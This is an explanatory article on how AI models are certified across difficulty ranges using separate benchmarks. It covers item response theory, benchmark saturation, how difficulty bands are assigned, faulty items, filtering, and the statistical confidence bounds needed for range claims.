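# Certifying an AI model across the full difficulty range with separate benchmarks

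## Difficulty bands and the claim that a model covers a whole range

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a method for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. They run the model on each question or task, called an *item*, and report the share it gets right. Most benchmarks cover a fairly narrow range of difficulty. One may contain word problems for schoolchildren, another may contain problems from national competitions, and a third may contain problems that research mathematicians made as hard as they could. To describe a model's ability across a whole subject, researchers therefore have to run several benchmarks and combine the results.

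Suppose a developer tests its model on separate mathematics benchmarks. The model scores 96% at school level, 95% at competition level and 93% at research level, and the developer concludes that it can do mathematics up to research level. Published scores come close to this. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports results from MathArena, a project that runs models on recent competitions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.67% on the Kangaroo school contest at levels 7–8 and 100% on the 2026 AIME, a leading American high-school competition. For research-level mathematics, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, lists a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier of a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. But these scores belong to two different models, and OpenAI's results table has no row for school or competition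 mathematics. A reader who concludes from that table that Astra can do mathematics up to research level is relying on general expectation for the lower levels.

### The success curve

A *difficulty band* is the part of the difficulty scale that one benchmark, or one tier of a benchmark, is meant to test. The *pass mark* is the agreed score a model needs to pass the band, which is 90% in the example. A *range claim* is the claim that a model's success probability is at least a stated level at every difficulty in a stated range. The developer's conclusion is an incomplete range claim because "can do" doesn't specify a level of success.

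A *success curve* plots a model's probability of success against item difficulty. It typically stays close to 1 for the easiest items, falls as difficulty increases, and flattens out near 0 for the hardest. A range claim at 90% means that the curve stays at or above 0.9 throughout the stated range.

Epoch AI plotted the scores of 2025 models against difficulty, using a ten-point scale based on expert ratings of competition problems. Other scales use how long people take or the record of who solved which problems. Several models scored above 95% at each rating from 2 to 5. At rating 6 the best score was GPT-5's 69%, and at rating 9 no model had solved anything. Newer models will have moved the drop toward higher ratings. The falling part of the curve, which matters most, was based on only four AIME problems at rating 6, with a student competition added as a check, and three problems at rating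 9. Epoch AI had no data at rating 1, the level of ordinary school word problems, because no competition that evaluators still run on models is that easy.

A benchmark score is much cruder than the success curve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score as the height of the curve at each item's difficulty, averaged over all the items. The score therefore depends on which difficulties the benchmark's makers chose as well as on the model. Suppose a benchmark has 90 routine questions and 10 hard ones. A model with a 92% chance of solving each question averages 92%, and so does a model that solves all the routine questions and two of the hard ones. Both pass a 90% threshold, but only the first model's success curve stays above 0.9.

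### Why one benchmark cannot cover the range

Statisticians who design examinations have long had a formula for the success curve. It belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of items together, on one scale. In the simplest version, with one parameter per item,

success probability = logistic(ability − difficulty), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

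When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the difference is 0 and the probability of success is one half. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. To fit the formula, Sun and colleagues collect the success rates of many models on many items and look for the abilities and difficulties that best account for them. They prefer this to counting how many models failed an item, since failure by a strong model is better evidence of difficulty than failure by a weak one. The formula assumes that every model's curve has the same S shape and that the curve can only fall as items get harder. The second assumption, called *monotonicity*, can be false.

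Suppose two models, one with ability 4 and one with ability 5, both take the same three tests. Within each test, all items have the same difficulty.

| Difficulty of the items | Expected score, ability 4 | Expected score, ability 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. On a hundred items of middling difficulty, it produces about 24 more correct answers, far more than chance would. On a hundred easy items, or a hundred very hard ones, it produces only about one more, a difference that chance can easily hide. The loss of information when a model solves nearly all the items is called the *ceiling effect*, and the loss when it solves nearly none is called the *floor effect*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same point about the value of benchmarks to regulators: a benchmark's ability to tell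 systems apart comes mostly from the items close to the current frontier.

These two effects limit what very high and very low scores can show about a whole range. A score of 99% on an easy test is good evidence about easy items, but it gives almost no clue to where the model's curve starts to drop. A model can score zero on a very hard test whether it is close to solving the items or nowhere near. When Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* appeared, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the institute's Open Problems, questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. It had made some novel observations on one of them, but the problem's author thought them fairly uninteresting, and they did not raise its score above zero.

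Evaluators keep building harder tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes the usual life of a benchmark. At first, the best models score below 50%. Scores then climb and level off, often at around 90–95%, and researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty answer keys and move on to something harder. In mathematics and science, the field moved in this way from school word problems (GSM8K) to high-school and college material (MATH and MMLU), and then to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 also climbed, and did so quickly. GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the tier's problems at least once in ten runs, and a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

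Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that it no longer works to build reasoning benchmarks that are text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts within hours. New benchmarks will have to give up at least one of those features, so the hardest tasks in the range will look rather different from the easiest.

Developers stop reporting scores on easier benchmarks once they consider them solved, so the models that now score highest on research problems may have no published scores on easy problems.

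### How many benchmarks have run out of room

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to count how many benchmarks have reached this state. They examined the best models' scores on 60 widely used text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it *stagnation* when the top models' scores cluster well below any such ceiling, which a better generation of models may change.

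They measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when the gap is large compared with it. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the five best scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error of the gap was 3.4 points, so R was about 0.3 and the index was 0.92.

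By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The "nearly half" figure is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, since very large benchmarks would otherwise look almost immune to saturation. MATH-500 then counts as a test of about 22 items. With all 500 items in the formula, the same five scores give an index of about 0.14, which falls in the study's "low" group. In the study's own sensitivity check, switching to the full item count left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same group but hardly changed their order, so the ranking of benchmarks by saturation is fairly solid.

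A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the factors. In the raw figures, 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five, but this difference was not statistically significant. Size has an effect partly because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation index even if the models' scores stay the same. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

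Saturation makes it hard to rank the top models, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, says a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. Saturation need not be a problem for certifying a band, because a model that scores 99% on a sound benchmark for that band has passed it. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can reflect real mastery of a task, but their index cannot establish that mastery. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99, yet its top models score around 79%, and none of them would pass a band that required 90%.

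### Three claims that are easily confused

"The model can do mathematics up to research level" has at least three readings, and people slide between them without noticing.

The claim that a model covers a whole range may mean that it is reliable at every level up to research mathematics. This is a range claim with a high success level, and it is the hardest reading to support. The evaluator needs plenty of items at every level, including the easy ones, and answer keys clean enough that a wrong answer is the model's fault. Vendrow and colleagues checked how often models really fail when they score the usual 95% on GSM8K. They removed 26 of 300 sampled questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. They did the same for fourteen other benchmarks, and on most of the cleaned sets, still none of the leading models of January 2025 had a perfect score. They call the hardest tasks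 a model can do consistently without error its *reliability frontier*, and the hardest tasks it can do at all its *capabilities frontier*.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence of reliability. A model that gets 1.1% of questions like those in the cleaned GSM8K set wrong will still answer all 274 correctly about one time in twenty. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one GSM8K question in May 2026. The author concedes that it is something of a trick question, which people get wrong too, and doubts that such mistakes matter much in practice.

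A weaker reading is that the model's ability *reaches* research level. A modest number of successes is enough to show this, provided that the problems are at that level and the evaluator can rule out lucky guesses and answers the model had already seen in training. Failures matter much less. For example, GPT-5 scored 69% at rating 6, but it solved each of those AIME problems at least once in four attempts, and Epoch AI attributed the shortfall to reliability rather than capability.

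The claim must also state the number of attempts, because a model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. More attempts do not help without limit. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, the share of problems it had solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. None of this evidence shows how a model performs at easier levels, and one that solves research-level mathematics problems may still make careless mistakes with fractions.

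In the remaining reading, "up to" is an upper limit, meaning the model has no ability *above* research level. People want this claim when they are worried about what a model might do, and successes on easier problems cannot support it. The evidence has to show that the strongest version of the model, with the best tools and instructions available, fails on enough different problems over enough attempts.

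A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, rated 8 and 9 for difficulty. The model failed every time, but a model with a 26% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. The choice of version also matters. The experimental version of Deep Think had solved both of the problems rated 8 at the 2025 Olympiad.

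Establishing an upper limit also requires a test that the model fails, so saturation is most limiting here. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is strong evidence that its ability reaches that level, but the score doesn't show how far beyond it the model's ability extends.

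## How benchmark designers assign difficulty and divide it into bands

Testing a claim about a range of difficulty requires first deciding which items are easy and which are hard. Some benchmark designers ask experts. Others count how many people or models solve each item, or build items using a procedure that should make them harder. A few don't rate difficulty and just discard items that current models can already solve. "Hard" means something different under each method, so the hard tiers of two benchmarks may have little in common.

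### Expert ratings

The simplest method is to ask someone who knows the subject how hard each problem is. MATH gives each problem a level from 1 to 5. GPQA's designers had two expert validators rate each science question on a four-point scale and averaged the ratings. FrontierMath's problem writers rate how much background a problem needs and how long an expert would take to find the key idea and carry it through. The benchmark's tiers run from problems for strong undergraduates to the research-level Tier 4.

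*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) objects that labels like these are too coarse to show how difficulty is spread within a benchmark. Two problems at level 5 of MATH can differ widely in difficulty, and the label doesn't show which is harder. The labels also can't be compared across benchmarks. From the labels alone, we can't tell whether MATH's level 5 ends well below FrontierMath's first tier or overlaps with it.

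Experts also judge how hard an item would be for a person, but different things are hard for models. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested language models on questions from professional certification exams in networking and security, which people typically need about 80% to pass. The best models reached that mark on the Cisco networking questions, but none scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring products from another vendor, Fortinet. Keppler and colleagues think the likely reason is that the web text used for training contains little vendor documentation. Two exams at a similar professional level for people therefore differed considerably in difficulty for models. The comparison is rough because the questions came from websites where candidates tend to share the items they found difficult or surprising.

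### How many people solve the item

Records of how people performed on a problem are better evidence of its difficulty than an opinion. Ding and colleagues collected such records for mathematics competitions, programming contests on the site Codeforces, and chess puzzles on Lichess. For the mathematics problems, they had the percentage of students who answered each one correctly.

Those percentages can mislead, because different people enter different competitions. Students qualify for the AIME by doing well in an easier contest, so a problem that half of the AIME entrants solve is harder than one that half of the entrants to the easier contest solve. Item response theory can correct for this if there is some information about how the two groups compare. Ding and colleagues found that the one-parameter formula worked best on their data, in some cases with an allowance for guessing. In its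 usual form, the version with guessing is

success probability = c + (1 − c) × logistic(ability − difficulty),

where c is the chance of a lucky guess. On a question with five options, c is about 0.2, so even a very weak test-taker's success curve flattens out near 20% instead of zero.

The programming and chess problems were rated with Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system for rating chess players. It treats each attempt as a game between the solver and the problem. A problem's rating rises a lot when a strong solver fails and only a little when a weak one does. Glicko-2 also allows for solvers improving over time, which matters on sites where people practise for years.

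This approach only works where many people have attempted the same items. Few research problems have such a record, so benchmark designers use expert ratings or, like the evaluation organisation METR, the time a skilled person needs. The need for records and automatic marking also limits which items a benchmark can include. Ding and colleagues left out proofs and any chess puzzle that takes more than one move. They based difficulty on human results for three of their six datasets. The other three, including GSM8K, had no human records, so the researchers estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, and "difficult" there means difficult for models rather than people.

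### How many models solve the item

Designers who care only about models can base difficulty directly on how often models fail. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about the regions of France and gave them to 32 fairly small open-weight models. They rated a question Easy if at least 80% of the models answered it correctly, Medium if 40–80% did, and Hard if 10–40% did. They treated any question below 10% as suspicious and sent it to human reviewers.

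The labels reflect how hard the questions are for those 32 models, but they are a poor guide for others. None of the 32 scored above 41% on the Hard questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which wasn't used to set the tiers, scored 88.8% on Hard, 96.6% on Medium and 99.3% on Easy. An earlier Gemini model had drafted the questions, and Almeida Carneiro and colleagues concede that this may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash. But GLM-5.3, from a different developer, scored 68.5% on Hard, which is also far above the small models.

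Sorting questions by the same answers that are later reported as scores creates a further problem. Some questions land in the Hard tier partly because several models happened to miss them, and some land in Easy because several guessed well. Part of this luck should disappear on a second attempt. CARTE has something close to one, because the models also answered with one solved example added to the prompt. With the example, 23 of the 32 models scored higher on Hard than without it, and 22 scored lower on Easy. The loss of luck would produce this pattern, although the example could also have affected the results.

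Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned difficulty in *LongBench Pro*, a benchmark of questions about long documents, using the results of five high-performing, five mid-performing and five low-performing models. An item is Extreme if at most one high-performing model answers it correctly. Of the remaining items, those that at most one mid-performing model answers correctly are Hard. Of the rest, those that at most one low-performing model answers correctly are Moderate, and all others are Easy.

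Using several models guards against the quirks of any single one, but the rule has an odd side effect. These are the scores, out of 100, of one model from the high-performing group and three from the low-performing group, all answering with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.8 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 31.7 |
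| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4 | 29.2 | 34.1 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 | 27.8 |

The three weaker models did better on Hard than on Moderate, probably in large part because of the sorting rule. An item counts as Moderate only if nearly all of the low-performing models fail it, but an item counts as Hard because the mid-performing models fail it, however many of the low-performing models succeed. Some weaker models outside the fifteen show the same dip, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 22.6 on Moderate and 28.6 on Hard. It may share weaknesses with its larger relative in the table.

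The four difficulty labels are in the right order for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its scores differ by only 3.4 points across the first three levels and fall much more at the fourth. Treating the levels as evenly spaced would therefore badly misrepresent the shape of its success curve.

### Building items to be harder

Designers who generate items by program can make them longer, add steps or add complications, and label the resulting items as harder. This takes little work and gives an unlimited supply of items. But the designer has to guess which changes make an item harder for a model, and a change meant to make it harder can make it easier.

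Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACESHOP*, built a test for models that check the work of shopping assistants. They started with 4,525 sound responses and made four flawed versions of each, with one, two, three or four planted defects. They describe the one-defect tier as the hardest when the task is to say whether a response is good or bad, because a single flaw is the easiest to overlook. For example, a model with a 50% chance of noticing each defect, independently of the others, would flag a response with one defect half the time and a response with four defects 94% of the time. The order might well reverse if the task were to find and explain every defect, since a response with four has more to untangle.

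Size is an equally unreliable guide to difficulty. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents logic puzzles of 15 types in English and Korean. In 7 of the types, the hard puzzles are no larger than the easy ones by the obvious measure of size. The hard English ciphers have 6–10 letters to decode, compared with 20–24 in the easy ones, but they add a second layer of encryption. One model scored 75% on the easy ciphers and 23% on the hard ones. The hard Sudokus use the same grid as the easy ones but start with fewer numbers filled in.

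### Tuning the bands to a reference model

Choi and colleagues set the difficulty of their puzzles using the scores of a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash. Their targets were 65–85% correct for Easy, 40–60% for Medium and 15–35% for Hard. For each kind of puzzle, they adjusted the generator's settings, generated 100 puzzles per tier and tested the model, repeating this until every tier was within its target range and neighbouring tiers were at least 10 points apart. For puzzles that translate directly, they tuned only the English version and reused its settings in Korean.

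This worked well for the reference model. Counting each language separately, there are 25 tasks with three tiers each, and 72 of the 75 tiers fell within their bands. The other three were Korean tiers with settings copied from English, and they were 2 to 7 points too easy.

No tier's target covers solve rates of 60–65% or 35–40% by the reference model. These gaps are narrow, and some puzzles may still fall within them, because the targets apply to a tier's average. A tier that averages 50% could contain a hundred puzzles that the model solves half the time, or fifty that it always solves and fifty that it never solves.

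The larger omission is puzzles that the reference model solves more than 85% of the time. NOLLI's Easy tier is meant to contain puzzles that this model gets wrong about a quarter of the time, so no tier is designed to show where the model becomes reliable. With a pass mark of 90%, the reference model would fail every tier by design. A stronger model can pass, but even its Easy result covers puzzles that gave an earlier model real trouble, so easier puzzles remain untested.

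Tuning until the score falls inside a band also risks some tiers getting there by luck. On 100 puzzles, a model with a true success rate of 50% will typically score about 5 points above or below it. To check for this, Choi and colleagues generated 50 fresh puzzles per tier for eight of the 25 tasks and retested the reference model. The tiers kept their order in all eight tasks, and 20 of the 24 tiers stayed in their bands. The other four missed by at most 7 points, which is about what chance would produce with 50 puzzles. This is reassuring for those eight tasks and that one model, but the other 17 tasks had no such check.

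Whether the order holds for other models matters more, since a benchmark has to test more than the reference model. Choi and colleagues tested 15 other models and excluded three that solved almost nothing. The remaining 12 models and 25 tasks give 300 model-task pairs. In 255 of these (85%), accuracy fell from Easy to Medium and again from Medium to Hard. Including ties raises the share to 94%, so in about 18 pairs the model scored higher on a supposedly harder tier.

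In one of these reversals, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59%, 54% and 77% on the Easy, Medium and Hard tiers of a task about Korean kinship terms. To make the task harder for the reference model, the designers added a lot of irrelevant conversation, but also shortened the chain of relations from four or five steps to two or three. A model that easily ignores irrelevant conversation but struggles with long chains would do better on the Hard tier. This is only a guess about Opus, but the same kind of reversal can happen whenever a tier is made harder in one way and easier in another.

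Even when the order holds, the bands may not. Choi and colleagues retuned a few of the tasks to two other reference models. This is how three models scored on English ciphers tuned to DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the reference) | 82% | 55% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 15% | 14% |

The tiers fall in the same order for all three models, which Choi and colleagues count as a success for their method. They claim only that the order carries over, and the table shows that the spacing between tiers varies by model. DeepSeek's scores fall fairly evenly from tier to tier, while Gemini's fall by 62 points between Easy and Medium, so almost the whole drop in its success curve lies between those two tiers. Bands that cover the range well for one model can therefore leave a large gap for another.

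### Why faulty items collect in the hardest band

Most large benchmarks contain some items with a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or missing information. If designers measure difficulty by how often models fail, these items look very hard, because even a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong.

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are faulty, and the best models fail all 30 plus 100 sound items that are too hard for them. Faulty items then make up 3% of the benchmark but 23% of the 130 items that look unsolvable. That share rises as models improve. Once only 10 of the sound items are still unsolved, 30 of the 40 items left in the "hardest band" are faulty.

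Before any filtering, reviewers for CARTE checked about a quarter of the draft questions and judged 7.2% of those incorrect. Another language model then screened the rest. Of the questions that remained, 190 were answered correctly by fewer than 10% of the 32 models. Reviewers examined these 190 and rejected 41 (22%), usually because the statistical sources disagreed or more than one answer was defensible.

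The reviewers confirmed the other 149, so a very low success rate justifies checking an item but not deleting it. Random guessing can also produce low rates on sound questions. If 32 models each guessed among five options, about 9% of those questions would get three or fewer correct answers.

Checking only the items that models fail also misses items that look easy because the answer key contains a popular mistake and the models make the same one. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues had no reason to send such items back for a second review.

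Some methods of writing hard questions tend to favor faulty ones. For LongBench Pro, language models drafted questions and answers from long documents, and human annotators counted a draft as challenging if at least one of five models got it wrong. A draft with a wrong reference answer easily meets that condition. Chen and colleagues therefore had two annotators check every item and a further expert review disputed cases. When they later audited 300 of the items, 97.3% had fully correct answers. At that rate, about 40 of the benchmark's 1,500 items would still have some fault, mostly a minor one. Faulty items are likely to be overrepresented at the Extreme level, which consists of items that nearly all of the strongest models get wrong.

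Faulty items limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 23% of the items in the hardest band have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every item correctly scores 77% and fails a 90% pass mark. An evaluator could mistake that 77% for the limit of the model's ability. A score well above 77% would also be suspicious, because the model would have to be reproducing errors in the key, perhaps after seeing them in training.

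### Filtering out what current models solve

Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions released in 2025, was designed to be too hard for the best models of the time. Each submitted question was first tried on several leading models and went on to human review only if they did badly on it. This filter guarantees low scores at launch, but it also limits the range of difficulty the benchmark covers, because it removes questions those models could answer well.

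Imagine a strict filter that gives each question to five equally able models, once each, and keeps it only if all five fail. If the models' mistakes are independent, the chance that a question survives is (1 − p)⁵, where p is each model's chance of solving it:

| Each model's chance of solving the question | Questions that survive the filter |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |
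| 90% | about 1 in 100,000 |

The filter is meant to remove the questions that models nearly always solve, but it also removes almost every question that they solve half the time and most of those that they solve 30% of the time. These questions are just below the frontier, where the success curve is falling. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, so more of them would survive than the table suggests, but the filter would still favour questions that are almost out of reach.

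Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of their certification benchmark by removing every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly. The filter cut 217 of the 437 questions and left only 14 of 43 in the smallest exam set. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly, while the score of Ministral 3B, one of the three models used as the filter, fell from 62% to 18%.

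Under the filtering rule, a question that Ministral answered correctly could stay in the benchmark only if both of the other small models got it wrong. Its 18% score is therefore mostly a result of the filtering, and it would be unfair to compare it with the score of a model that wasn't part of the filter. The same caution applies to any benchmark whose designers report low scores for the models they filtered against.

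Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions, because the filter models fail a question with a wrong answer key as reliably as they fail a hard one. If 20 of 1,000 submitted questions are faulty and the filter removes 900 sound ones, the faulty share rises from 2% to 20%. Human review after the filter therefore has to be much stricter than for an ordinary set of questions.

Combining an older, saturated benchmark with a newly filtered one gives a developer many items that its model almost always solves and many that models of that generation almost never solved. It gives few items that the model would solve about half the time, because the newer benchmark's designers discarded most of them.

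## What follows logically from passing each band

Suppose an evaluator has sorted the items into sensible bands, removed the faulty ones, and found that a model scores at least 90% in every band. How far this supports a range claim depends partly on how many items each band contains and partly on what the evaluator assumes about the difficulties that no item tested.

### Inside one band

Because a score is an average, a band score of 90% can hide a tenth of the items that the model always fails. Higher scores leave less room for this. Call the model's average success probability over the band m, and suppose that its success probability is below some level t on a share s of the items. It can't be above 1 on the rest, so

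m < s × t + (1 − s), which rearranges to s < (1 − m) / (1 − t).

If the average m is 0.97, the model's success rate can be below one half on at most 6% of the items in the band, but it can be below 0.9, and so miss a 90% range claim, on almost 30% of them.

The evaluator doesn't know m either, only the score on the items that happened to be in the test. Suppose the model gets 30 out of 30. If its true failure rate were p, its chance of doing this would be (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%, about 9.5% in this case. Thirty successes in a row only just support a claim of 90% success, and stronger claims need far longer runs:

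| Success rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

For runs longer than about 30, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests, where a failure is a harmful answer. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on the 313-prompt StrongREJECT test. The largest test the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on that test, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.14%, which still doesn't rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

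Most models make some mistakes, so the pass mark has to be higher than the success rate the evaluator wants to show. On a 100-item test with a pass mark of 90%, a model whose true success rate is just under 90% passes about 58% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% passes about 10% of the time. To show a rate above 90% with 95% confidence, the evaluator has to require 96 correct answers, which even a model with a true rate of 95% would reach only 44% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test. Its procedure fixes the risk of certifying an unreliable model in advance, then calculates the risk of rejecting a reliable one. Because a language model marks the answers, the procedure also adjusts the threshold for marking errors.

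Many evaluators calculate their error bars with a formula that fails near a perfect score: the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of score × (1 − score) / number of items. For 30 out of 30, the square root is zero, so the formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, implying no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. Even with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

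The bootstrap, a popular alternative, repeatedly resamples the model's own results and measures how much the average varies. If the results contain no failures, neither will any resample, so this method also misses the uncertainty. In simulations with 30 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rate about 80% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals. On data from real evaluations, the bootstrap did better, at 91%, but still fell short of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian calculation, and consider the exact method behind the 9.5% figure somewhat too cautious. The difference is small in this example, since a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives a bound of 9.2%.

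A benchmark's total size doesn't justify confidence about one part of it. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, but some categories contained fewer than three. Even three successes out of three rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator might divide a band into five narrower bands to check that the model doesn't always fail in one of them. Showing a success rate of at least 90% in each, at the same confidence, takes 29 straight successes per narrower band, or 145 in all.

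### Random sampling and independence

These bounds assume that the items are a random sample and that the model's results on them are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the sampling assumption explicit by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The error bar then shows how precisely the benchmark score estimates the model's average score over that population.

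Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical modelling of benchmark results in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the American standards agency NIST. They distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, a model's success rate on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its success rate on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe. Some evaluators only need benchmark accuracy, but a claim about a difficulty band is a claim about generalized accuracy, because it covers more than the hundred problems in the test.

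Benchmark designers seldom draw items at random. If most of the items in a band come from its easier end, the bound applies to that end, regardless of how the band is labeled. Adding more items of the same sort narrows the error bar but doesn't reduce the bias.

When results depend on each other, the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error for an Anthropic model about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about a thousand independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the same correction nearly doubled the standard error.

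Running the same questions again doesn't solve this. Thirty correct answers to one question show that the model is reliable on that question, but they are close to a single observation about the band. Repeated runs remove some of the noise in each question's result, but in Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they can reduce the variance of the score by at most two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only new questions reduce it.

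### Confidence in several bands at once

When an evaluator states a separate 95% bound for each of three bands, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is false can be as high as 14% with three bands and 40% with ten. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident in each bound, but not in all of them together.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the bounds. To be 95% confident in three bounds at once, the evaluator allows each one an error of 1.67% instead of 5%. Showing a success rate of at least 90% then takes 39 straight successes per band instead of 29. With ten bands, it takes 51 per band. The correction works whether or not the errors are independent.

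*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) certifies systems that decide when a language model should decline to answer. It sets limits on two error rates and splits a total error allowance of 10% equally between them. One policy made 8 errors in 22 trials (36%), but with so few trials the upper bound on its error rate was 56%, so it failed the 50% limit. Another policy made 6 errors in 22 trials and passed with an upper bound of 47%. Comparisons between models need a similar adjustment. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after the adjustment.

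A single all-or-nothing certificate doesn't need the correction. Suppose the evaluator fixes the bands and the required success rate in advance, and certifies the model only if it passes a 5% test in every band. A model that is substandard in at least one band must pass that band's test to get the certificate, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%, however many other bands there are. This protection disappears if the evaluator redraws the bands after seeing the results or reports only the ones the model passed.

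Requiring a perfect score in every band rejects more good models as the number of bands grows. A model with a true success rate of 99% has a 74% chance of getting 30 out of 30 in one band, but a 40% chance of doing so in all three and a 5% chance in all ten. To avoid rejecting such models, an evaluator has to use more items and allow a few failures, so certifying a model across many bands takes a lot of testing.

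### Where an item is informative

The bounds so far treat each band on its own. If an evaluator is willing to trust the formula from item response theory, results at one difficulty also provide evidence about others, and the value of an item depends on how close its difficulty is to the model's ability. Under the one-parameter formula, an item contributes

information = p × (1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of solving it. An item at the model's own level has p = 0.5 and contributes 0.25 units. An item 3 units easier or harder has p = 0.95 or 0.05 and contributes about 0.045, so it takes between five and six such items to replace one at the right level. The contributions add up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

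With a fixed number of items, a test designer therefore has to choose between precision and range. These are approximate standard errors for two tests of 100 items each:

| Test | Model's ability 0 | Ability 3 | Ability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items at difficulty 0 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Items spread evenly from −5 to 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The concentrated test is clearly better for a model at ability 0 and nearly useless for one at ability 5. The spread-out test is passable for all three models, but it has only about ten items in each unit of difficulty. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, so this test could estimate a model's ability fairly well without certifying 90% success at any particular difficulty.

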